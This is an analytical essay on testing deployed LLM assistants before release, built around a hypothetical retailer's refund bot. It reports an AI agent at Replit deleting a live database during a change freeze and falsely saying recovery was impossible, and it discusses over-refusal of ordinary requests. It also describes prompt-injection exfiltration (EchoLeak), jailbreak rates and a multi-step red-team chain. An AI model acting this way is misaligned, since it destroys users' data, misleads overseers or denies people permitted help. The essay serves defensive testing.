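Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files, so it processes text from outsiders alongside private data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on it that security researchers at Aim Labs discovered. An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot disguised as ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve this email along with internal documents, and its answer would then send confidential details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

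Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* traces the exposure to Copilot's default settings, so a customer could be vulnerable without misconfiguring anything.

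The EchoLeak attack got past three defences that Microsoft had already built into Copilot: a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and browser rules that restricted where a page could load content from. It is unclear how Microsoft tested these defences before release, so EchoLeak isn't evidence that a passed scan gave false assurance. But it is a good reason to test the whole configuration, because the attack relied partly on another Microsoft service that the browser rules trusted. A scan that only sent planted emails to the model and scored its replies would not have tested that service.

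In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make such attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He counts about a dozen earlier products with the same kind of weakness. The retailer's prototype met none of these conditions. The live assistant has access to customers' addresses and strangers' emails, and it will meet all three conditions as soon as the team lets it answer those emails.

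### A deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying it out. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Fortune (2025) reported that a freeze on all changes was in force at the time. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion in a post reproduced by NDTV and called it "unacceptable".

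Lemkin's company, SaaStr, considers the agent's direct access to the production database during development the biggest problem. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used the same database for preview, testing and production. The freeze evidently left this access in place, so it worked only if the agent complied. The damage was smaller than it first seemed, because a backup existed even though the agent had claimed that recovery was impossible. Heise online also reports that the application was a demo with real data and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

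It is unclear how Replit had tested the agent beforehand. A scan of hostile prompts might well have missed the fault, since nobody was attacking. The same command would have been a minor nuisance on a test database. Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that new applications now start with a clean production database, changes go into a separate development database, and developers have to move them into production themselves. This protects live data even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. For the same reason, the retailer should enforce its $100 cap in the payment software and not only in the system prompt.

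### Account takeovers through Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers used an AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. They asked it to send a verification code to an email address that did not belong to the account, and it sent the code (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. The true number of people affected may be lower. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls the count for that state an upper bound, because the accounts' owners may have requested some of the resets.

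According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the assistant "functioned as intended", but a bug in separate code prevented the system from properly checking whether the email address matched the account. If that is correct, this was not prompt injection, and the model may have done nothing wrong when it passed on the request. A mock reset tool would have replaced the code that failed, so a scan of a prototype with such a tool could not have found the bug. Meta's letter covers the repairs but not the testing before release, so it is unknown whether Meta tested the assistant that way.

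Meta may also have changed the assistant after launch. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Meta announced the assistant in December 2025, and IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026) reports that by spring the assistant could reset passwords on request. It is unclear when the assistant gained this ability. If Meta added it after launch, pre-launch tests could not have covered it.

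### Change after release

The retailer's assistant will keep changing too. The model's provider releases new versions and withdraws old ones. Staff rewrite the system prompt after complaints and update the returns policy before Christmas, and a developer eventually adds a tool for rebooking deliveries. Even a small edit, such as adding "make exceptions for upset customers" to the system prompt, can let attackers get more by pretending to be upset.

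Suppose the team makes two changes a month, and each has an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw. The probability that an initially sound assistant goes a year without gaining such a flaw is then 0.95^24, or about 29%.

Model updates are the most thoroughly measured of these changes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. In one type of attack, a second model reworded each request once to make it more persuasive. In the other, it tried many versions and refined the most promising ones based on the replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

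| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Under the retailer's 1% limit, Fable 5 would have passed the persuasion test, and its successor Fable 5.1 would have failed it with a rate 18 times as high. Some of this rise may be due to the attacker. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and an attack that gets only one try depends heavily on how well the attacker writes. Fable 5 also did better in the adaptive search partly because it often gave no reply. On the prompts that the models answered, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, and the newer model was clearly harder to break.

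The models also failed on different requests. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests, such as exploit development, while persuasion worked against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. A team that reruns only the prompts that succeeded last time would miss much of the change. Franco tested the models without an application around them, so the rates themselves don't apply to the retailer's assistant.

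Agents show a similarly mixed pattern. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models from nine product families with their predecessors in 40 scenarios that test whether an agent breaks rules to reach a goal. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four. With only 40 scenarios, some of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers base their claim mainly on the increases in the GPT and Grok families. Minor updates can also increase risk. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that the risk of misuse in tasks such as translating a harmful text rose between two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and between two of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those models are long out of date, but the retailer still can't tell from a version number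 whether an update will make its assistant safer. If the provider allows it, the retailer should stay on a fixed version and scan the new one before switching.

### Scanning a staging copy or the live application

Many of these differences shrink or disappear if the team scans a staging copy, a duplicate of the live application that customers can't reach. The copy can have the same model version, system prompt, filters and tool code, and the team can update it before every change to the live application. The team could also scan the live application itself. A pass on either is much better evidence than a pass on the prototype.

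A staging copy must still differ from the live application somewhere, usually in what its tools connect to. The payment company's test service might approve every refund, while the real one rejects some and holds others for review. In OpenAI's deployment simulations, tools that behaved differently from the live ones caused several of the largest errors. Copying real emails and orders into staging makes the test more realistic, but a successful test attack then exposes real customers' data.

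The copy may also be less separate from the live system than the team believes. At Replit, an agent working in development could delete live data. Before the scan, the retailer can check for this by changing an invented order in staging and confirming that the live database does not change.

A scan of the live application uses the real tools, so successful attacks can do real damage. If the scan sends 1,000 refund attacks and 2% succeed, the retailer pays out 20 refunds. It can get the money back if it used its own test accounts, but it can't recall an email the assistant has sent to a real customer. Unless the team removes every email it planted for the scan, the assistant may also retrieve one later while helping somebody else. A responsible team will therefore leave the most destructive attacks out of a live scan, which means a pass provides no evidence about them.

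The retailer can run the destructive attacks on the staging copy and a smaller set on the live application. The live tests would use invented customers and refunds of a few cents to the retailer's own card, with someone ready to switch off the refund tool. Large refunds through the real payment system would remain untested. But if the payment software enforces the $100 cap, a developer can test the cap without involving the model by requesting a $101 refund.

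### When to scan again and when to revise the threat model

A new scan is enough when a change may affect how often known attacks work but gives nobody a new way or reason to attack. Such changes include a new model version, an edited system prompt, different filter settings and a returns policy rewritten by the retailer's own staff. They also include an added language, if the team translates the prompts and checks that the judge can read the replies. Erez and colleagues paid about $15 for a garak scan, so the retailer can probably afford one after every such change. For pages that change every week, it is better to scan on a fixed schedule.

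The team needs to revise the threat model before scanning again if a change lets in new attackers, opens a new route for outside text or increases what an attack can achieve. The old prompts would test only for the old aims. When the retailer connects the mailbox, people who have never opened the chat window can send the assistant instructions, and no prompt typed into that window imitates them. The same applies to connecting the payment system, adding a tool that sends emails, admitting customers who haven't logged in and storing a new kind of personal data. Willison's three ingredients are a useful check because a harmless-looking change may supply the missing one.

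Raising the refund cap from $100 to $1,000 does not change how likely each attack is to work, but people who would not bother for $100 may try for $1,000. The retailer can keep its scan results, but it has to revise its estimates of how many people will attack and how much it could lose. Lowering the cap usually requires neither a new scan nor a new threat model, as long as a developer confirms that the payment software enforces the lower figure.

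## Harms that scored replies do not show

Suppose the retailer replaces the model in its assistant with code that answers every message with the same apology. The attack success rate is now zero, and the four premises examined so far all hold. The judge correctly records no successes, more attempts wouldn't produce any, an adaptive attacker does no better than a fixed list, and the retailer releases exactly what it scanned. But customers can't use the assistant to find out when their sofas will arrive, and the scorecard doesn't show this.

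Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots* quotes a Wired article of February 2024 about GOODY-2, a joke chatbot that refuses every request. Its makers recommend it for customer service on their website, *The world's most responsible AI model*, and show it declining to discuss the return of a pair of boots because returns involve consumerism. In a mock table of results, GOODY-2 scores 99.8% on an invented safety test and 0% on three accuracy tests.

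No retailer would release GOODY-2, but a team that fails a scan will probably tighten the system prompt or the filters, which can make the assistant refuse ordinary requests too. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, therefore count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They work for Scale, which sells red teaming. They write four requests on each topic and check that the model's caution rises with the risk. The retailer could have a test customer ask for the address on their own order, a change to that address, the address of a friend they sent a gift to, and a stranger's address. An assistant that refuses all four would fail this test, even though it would pass a scan that contains only the last request.

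NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as guardrail violations when it piloted a set of tests for AI applications. Red teamers who attacked an assistant for television viewers could succeed by getting it to reveal a plot twist or withhold harmless information about the actors' other shows.

Studies disagree about whether models that resist harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful replies to toxic ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 0.16% of toxic prompts and Llama-3-8B to 0.30%, so both would pass the retailer's 1% limit. But Llama refused 11% of the harmless prompts, while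 Qwen refused only 0.8%. Those harmless prompts look dangerous, so ordinary customers would probably meet fewer refusals. *SSP-Bench* (2026), by contrast, reports a strong correlation (0.84) between safety and the refusal of harmless questions. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions.

The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain why their results disagree. A pass provides no information about refusals if the first result is typical, but is a mild warning that the application may refuse too often if the second is. Either way, the team has to measure refusals separately.

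With 495,000 ordinary messages a month and only 5,000 attacks, even a small rise in refusals affects many customers. Suppose a stricter system prompt cuts the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.1% but makes the assistant refuse an additional 1% of ordinary messages. The change would prevent ten successful attacks a month and cause 4,950 more refusals of ordinary messages, or 495 for every successful attack prevented. That may be worth it if a successful attack exposes payment records, but hardly if it exposes a delivery date.

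### Untested harms and harms that one reply cannot show

A judge could detect excessive refusal by reading a customer's question and the assistant's refusal. Scans for harmful content leave this harm untested only because they send no harmless questions. The team can cover it by adding new prompts and a new success criterion. It can do the same for bad advice on assembling a wardrobe, or on any other topic that a particular scanner omits.

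Other harms would escape even a perfect judge if it saw only one prompt and one reply, because whatever makes the reply harmful lies elsewhere. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Does the judge need facts from outside the transcript?
2. Does the harm build up over a long conversation?
3. Does it appear only across many users or over time?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the harm just hasn't been tested for. If any answer is yes, a test may still be possible, but the team has to give the judge more material, such as the returns policy, the whole conversation, or replies to many customers at once.

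| Harm | What one prompt and one reply leave out | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of ordinary requests | Nothing | Harmless prompts, with each refusal counted as a failure |
| Plausible wrong answers | The correct answer | Questions whose answers staff have checked |
| Disclosure to the wrong person | Who is asking and what they may see | Test accounts with different records |
| Weakening safeguards | The earlier messages | Long simulated conversations, with every reply scored |
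| Emotional dependence | How the relationship develops | Simulated users over many sessions, and interviews with real ones |
| Flattery | What the assistant tells people of the opposite opinion | The same question asked from both sides |
| Over-reliance | What users do with the answer | Trials that observe whether volunteers check a wrong answer |
| Unequal service | How the assistant treats everyone else | Matched requests, with results broken down by group |

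Some existing tools cover parts of this table. Scanners with multi-turn attacks test the early part of a conversation, and some benchmarks compare how a model treats different groups. A trigger planted in a model or its training data is a borderline case, because a single exchange would reveal it if the prompt contained the secret phrase. A team that doesn't know the phrase is very unlikely to guess it, so it should check where the model and data came from.

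### Facts that the judge does not have

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

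Moffatt wasn't attacking the chatbot, and its reply was polite, relevant and linked to the page with the correct rule. A judge checking the reply for abuse, private data or dangerous instructions would have cleared it, as would one checking whether it was helpful. Only someone who had read the airline's policy could tell that the reply was wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but an assistant built on one can make the same mistake.

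Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This was a small-claims decision about one passenger, but a retailer would be unwise to assume that a link to the returns policy will excuse a wrong answer. The sum was small only because one person claimed it. If an assistant gave the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers and each lost as much as Moffatt did, their losses would total about C$650,000.

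An accuracy test can catch such answers. The retailer's staff could write 300 questions about returns, deliveries and refunds, and give the judge the correct answer to each. If the assistant gets all 300 right, the usual upper bound on its error rate for similar questions is about 1%. As with attacks, 30 wordings of a question about one rule provide less evidence than questions about 30 different rules. Staff have to update the answers whenever the policy changes, or the judge will mark outdated deadlines as correct.

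Red teaming can also test accuracy. NIST asked its red teamers to make a travel assistant confidently state falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Many false answers are harder to recognise than that one. In one set of 741 judgements from the pilot, expert annotators could not determine in 111 cases whether the application had violated its guardrail. The counts don't show why, but an annotator who is unsure whether a recipe contains an allergen needs the ingredient list more than a stricter definition of harm.

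Whether a reply discloses information to the wrong person also depends on facts outside the transcript. "Your sofa will arrive at 14 Mill Lane on Tuesday" is good service if the person asking ordered the sofa but a breach of privacy if she is the buyer's former partner, and the two transcripts can be identical. In the Instagram takeovers described earlier, Meta's assistant sent a code to an email address, which would have been correct if the address had belonged to the account's owner.

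A reply may leak the data of someone who has nothing to do with the conversation. hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend* gives an affected customer's account of an error at an Australian bank. According to the customer, a bank employee asked ChatGPT for the phone number of Secretlab, which makes chairs, and gave the result to a customer. The number belonged to a director of Secret Lab, an unrelated company that also banks there. This is only one side's account, but if it is right, a judge scoring ChatGPT's reply would have seen a plausible phone number for a chair company and would have needed other records to learn whose it was.

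The retailer can test for disclosure with two invented customers, Anna and Ben, whose records share no details. The tester logs in as Anna and asks ordinary and hostile questions, and a program searches every reply for Ben's data. The tester then swaps the accounts. This catches leaks that a judge who can't see which customer is logged in would miss, including those caused by ordinary questions. The test covers only the routes the tester uses, so the team should repeat it for guests who haven't logged in and for customers who write by email.

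An application can disclose private data without including it in a reply. Maiberg (2026), in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach*, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of millions of private user messages left exposed by the app Chat & Ask AI. Scoring replies would miss this exposure whatever the prompts or judge, because every reply could be harmless while the stored conversations are exposed. An ordinary security test of the storage could find the problem without sending the model any messages.

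### Conversations that go wrong slowly

After the assistant refuses a request, the user can rephrase it, add a reason and ask for a smaller favour. If the assistant agrees, that exchange becomes part of the context for its later replies.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. A scan that sends only the first message would correctly record a safe reply but miss any later failure.

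OpenAI gave no figures for the decline. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured it in three open models. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice or about building weapons. A second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of safe replies at three points.

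| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All three models would have passed a single-message test of these weapons requests with no recorded failures. By the 51st reply, at most 44% of replies were safe in any row. The share of long conversations that stayed safe throughout can't be higher than that, and may be much lower, because a conversation can return to safe replies after an unsafe one.

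This small study used only two requests, its simulated user never gave up, and no person checked the classifier's labels. The size of the decline is therefore weak evidence about the larger model that the retailer probably rents. But the decline appeared in all six combinations, and its direction matches OpenAI's account of ChatGPT.

Salmani and Lewis also found that the assistants' replies kept getting worse after the simulated user's messages had become milder. They suggest that the assistants were following the precedent of their own earlier concessions, but caution that the classifier may have missed the harmful aim behind a mild follow-up question. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides some support for the first explanation from a different task. Models given maths problems piece by piece did worse than models given them whole, but they recovered part of the loss when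 researchers removed the models' earlier replies from the conversation.

The same weakness can affect customers who mean no harm. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that leading models performed 39% worse on average in simulations when a user revealed a task over several messages than when the user stated it all at once. The models guessed at missing details early and then relied on those guesses. A customer might complain about a late delivery and mention only in the fourth message that the sofa was a discounted display model. If the assistant has already promised a full refund, it may stand by the promise even though the policy excludes display models.

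A conversation can be risky even if no reply violates a rule. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested chatbots in long mental health conversations with simulated patients. It attributes the risk to long-term empathy and comfort that gradually make a patient dependent on the chatbot, rather than to a single obvious violation.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that psychological risk can grow over many messages and that checks on individual replies can miss it. A judge that reads the whole conversation could at least detect that the assistant never encourages the patient to talk to anyone else.

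OpenAI has since built tests for risks that emerge over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. On tests of risks that emerge only when the model connects separate conversations, it reports gains of 39% and 52%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and gives no starting rates, so readers cannot tell how many unsafe responses remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%.

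The retailer can test long conversations the way Salmani and Lewis did, but the computation required rises quickly with length. If every message has the same length and the software processes the whole conversation again for each reply, it processes about 2,600 times as much text for 51 replies as for one (51 squared). This may be one reason most multi-turn tests stop after three to ten turns. Limiting the length of conversations is a precaution that takes less computation. If the retailer has tested its assistant for up to ten replies, it can start a new conversation after the tenth. This would annoy a few customers with complicated problems, and it wouldn't help with risks that span several conversations.

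### Harms that appear only in comparison

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic: it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes the tests it ran before the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

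The two kinds of test failed for different reasons. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI began adding a sycophancy test afterwards. The user trial did expose people to the flattery, but it recorded whether they liked the replies, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI also suspects that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem.

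A flattering reply can look reasonable by itself. If a customer writes that a green sofa would suit a small room, the assistant may agree, and no product sheet can prove it wrong. The retailer can detect flattery by having a second test customer write that the sofa would not suit the room. If the assistant agrees with both, it is repeating the customer's opinion. A judge must see both replies to detect this, but the test is easy to automate.

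Over-reliance is harder to measure, because it depends on what people do after they read the answer. A customer who has had 20 correct answers from an assistant may order a sofa without measuring the door. To test for this, the retailer could give volunteers a shopping task, plant one wrong answer, count how many check it, and tell them about the error afterwards. Asking people whether they trust the assistant is easier but less informative, since trust in a reliable assistant is justified.

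NIST asked its field testers such questions after they used the applications for everyday tasks, and compared their ratings with those of expert annotators. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk, the field testers rated a travel assistant 1.67 and a meal planner 2.03, while the annotators rated them 3.06 and 3.56. The field testers rated the television assistant as riskier than the annotators did, at 5.00 compared with 3.58. Because the two groups answered different questions, the gaps are only a hint that users and experts can each overlook problems that the other group notices.

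The pilot also compared field testing with red teaming and with model testing, which used a short fixed list of prompts. Each method produced the highest risk score for one of the three applications. For the television assistant, model testing gave a score of 2.29, red teaming 3.55 and field testing 4.29. For the meal planner, the order was reversed, with model testing at 6.30, red teaming at 3.39 and field testing at 2.80. The sample was too small to show which method is best, with three applications and fewer than ten fixed prompts for each. But if a team had used only one method, its view of an application would have depended on which one it chose.

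A single reply cannot show unequal service, because inequality is a relation between replies. Suppose the retailer's assistant is allowed to make exceptions for late returns, and grants them to 60% of customers with one kind of surname and 50% of customers with another. Every refusal and every exception follows the policy, so a reviewer would find the problem only by comparing the rates for the two groups.

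Al Hasan and Biswas found that models handle prompts differently depending on which group the prompts mention. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people and 12% that referred to Latinos, compared with about 9% of harmless prompts overall. In one case, a related model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata, a model from India, gave harmful replies to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the study. The prompts were about these groups but not necessarily written by their members, so the study doesn't measure how an assistant treats its customers.

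Averages can hide large differences between groups. If an assistant refuses 16% of harmless requests from 2% of its customers and 1% from everyone else, the overall refusal rate is only 1.3%. Breaking the results down by group reveals the gap, but the groups may ask for different things. If Polish-speaking customers send more requests for refunds outside the time limit, the assistant will refuse them more often even if it treats everyone alike. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for a similar effect, since some groups appear in toxic prompts more often than others.

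The retailer can avoid this problem by sending matched requests that differ only in the customer's name or language. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 390 requests for each group. Detecting a difference of two percentage points would take nearly 10,000 for each, which is more than many scans send in total. The retailer may therefore be able to detect small differences only in the live application's records, if it can lawfully link those records to the groups it wants to compare.

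## What else a release decision needs

Hardly anyone who works on AI testing claims that a clean scan is enough to justify a release. People in the field disagree about how much of the remaining work can be automated, and many of them sell some part of that work.

### Toolmakers and critics

*Stop Guessing* is a blog post by Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells an automated red-teaming product called Prisma AIRS. It describes a prototype that answers every question in the demo but fails once real users arrive. Palo Alto Networks argues that a fixed set of tests covers only what its writers thought of, and that no company can hire enough people to test every version against the attacks that appear each week. It says automated attackers can find weak points "in minutes rather than months", so the business can deploy "with confidence".

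This argument is strongest on frequency. If the retailer changes its assistant twice a month, it can't bring in experts every time, but it can run a $15 scan. A modest test after every change may well catch more than an excellent test once a year. However, the post gives no figures for how much confidence a pass should add, and even this toolmaker doesn't treat a pass as sufficient. The post calls manual testing essential and says the next one in the series will explain why "runtime security" (protection of the live application) is the only way to trust AI in real use.

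Microsoft's own red team agrees that automation helps testing to scale. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that PyRIT let them move from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation, which covers more risks and helps to estimate how often a failure occurs. But they warn against using such tools to remove people from the process. They also say that defences can reduce the risk of attack but not eliminate it, so developers must assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output.

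Microsoft has several interests here, because it develops PyRIT, offers a scanner built on it and sells many of the applications that the red team attacks. As a seller, it benefits if customers accept that no application can be completely secure. Professional red teamers also benefit if employers believe that people are indispensable. Still, Microsoft weakens its own sales pitch by telling customers that its tool is not enough, which is some reason to believe the claim.

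In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2024) examined six published red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release. Developers often did not disclose what they had fixed. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without saying what it found or fixed. They argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They don't apply that phrase to red teaming itself, which in every case they studied revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

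The fact that all six exercises were followed by a release is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that cancels a product has little reason to publish its tests, and a company that repairs what the testers found may be right to release. The exercises also concerned models and large chatbots from 2023 or earlier, not a shop's assistant. But the explanation that Feffer and colleagues offer applies to the retailer too. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has conflicting interests, and an outside team usually lacks the power to block one. These critics don't sell scanners, although one of them acknowledges funding from PwC, which tests AI applications for clients.

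Firms that sell expert testing have an equally plain interest in recommending it. David Sully, co-founder of the testing firm Advai, calls adversarial testing an "expert-led craft" in a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), and tells readers who don't do it that they probably know their system less well than they think. Buyers should also check vendors' arithmetic. In another guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI, writes that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The correct figure would have strengthened his argument that brute-force testing is impractical, but a customer who believed the wrong one would put far too much trust in 10,000 prompts without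 a failure.

### What expert testers add

Experts mainly make up for the limited range of inputs in a scan, because they can look for attacks that nobody has listed. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Each step exploited a different weakness, and the testers wrote the prompts by hand.

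In another operation, the weakness was outside the model. An application that processed videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a tester could reach the service's internal network by uploading a specially made file. No text prompt would have revealed this, and the model's replies might have been perfect throughout. By finding it, the testers also corrected the assumption that serious harms show up in scored replies.

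Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the worst outcome and work backwards. For the retailer, one such outcome is a stranger receiving the refund for someone else's order. A tester would list every way to request a refund, every text field the assistant reads and every check between the request and the payment. Making this list may take a day before anyone sends a prompt, but it could reveal the support mailbox that the scan did not cover.

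Experts can also correct the scoring in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise find language-model judges less reliable. AI Verify Foundation gives an example from summaries of medical reports. A standard quality score may give every claim in the source equal weight, but if a colonoscopy summary gets the number of polyps wrong, the rest of its score hardly matters. A loan specialist could similarly correct the scoring of the retailer's replies about credit.

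Human testing improves the sample of attacks much less. After a few failed campaigns, the true success rate could still lie anywhere in a wide range, and people don't necessarily try varied attacks. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. The retailer should therefore pay testers for finding new kinds of failure rather than for the number of bad replies they collect.

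Expert time is also expensive. In the Singapore pilot, many applications needed 50 to 100 hours of work from the two companies involved, across all kinds of testing. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs $5,000 to $10,000. Whether this is worth paying depends on what the application can do.

### Two assistants with the same clean scan

Suppose the retailer scans two assistants with 1,000 independent prompts each, and an accurate judge records no successful attacks. The first assistant has no tools and answers shop staff's questions from product sheets and the returns policy, all of which are already on the public website. The second talks to customers and issues refunds.

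An employee who gets past the staff assistant's safeguards may make it swear, but it has no access to customer records and can't send money. Even if the scan missed a jailbreak that works every time, the damage would be small. The assistant is more likely to cause harm by misstating a returns deadline that an employee then repeats to a customer. The retailer should spend its next day of testing on 100 questions with known answers. It should also confirm that the document folder contains only public files and tell staff not to paste customers' details into the chat. Release is reasonable once these steps are done.

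For the refund assistant, the clean scan is compatible with up to 15 successful attacks among 5,000 attempts a month. If each success yields one refund, the most the retailer can lose is

monthly loss = successful attacks × refund cap

With a $50 cap, that is 15 × $50 = $750. With a $5,000 cap, it is $75,000. If the assistant saves the retailer $10,000 a month in staff time, release makes financial sense with the $50 cap, but passing the scan would not justify release with the $5,000 cap.

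The cap also protects the retailer if the scan was less informative than it seemed. The second row of the table uses the earlier example, in which the judge misses 37% of successes and the 1,000 prompts come from only 50 seeds. The third row shows what the retailer could lose if it had no evidence about the success rate.

| Evidence about attacks | Successes possible per month | Loss with $50 cap | Loss with $5,000 cap |
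|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan, all assumptions hold | 15 | $750 | $75,000 |
| Clean scan, weaker judge and related prompts | 160 | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| No scan | 5,000 | $250,000 | $25 million |

With the $50 cap, release makes sense in the second row but not in the third, so the retailer still needs the scan. With a $5,000 cap, the retailer would need 100,000 clean independent attempts to bring the possible loss down to $750 by scanning alone, which is much harder than lowering the cap by changing one number in the payment software.

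A low refund cap probably also reduces the number of attacks, because someone who would spend a weekend trying to get a $5,000 refund may not bother for $50. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of security work as making an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker.

Limits on permissions and spending reduce the damage when one of the five premises is false, but they don't make any of the premises true. They work only if ordinary software, not the model, enforces them. A spending cap must also match the way an attack could work. If a successful prompt can trigger 40 refunds on one order, a cap of $50 per refund allows a loss of $2,000, so the payment software should also limit refunds per order. A total limit of $500 a day would hold the monthly loss to about $15,000 however many attacks succeed, but an attacker who used up the allowance would leave real customers waiting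 until the next day.

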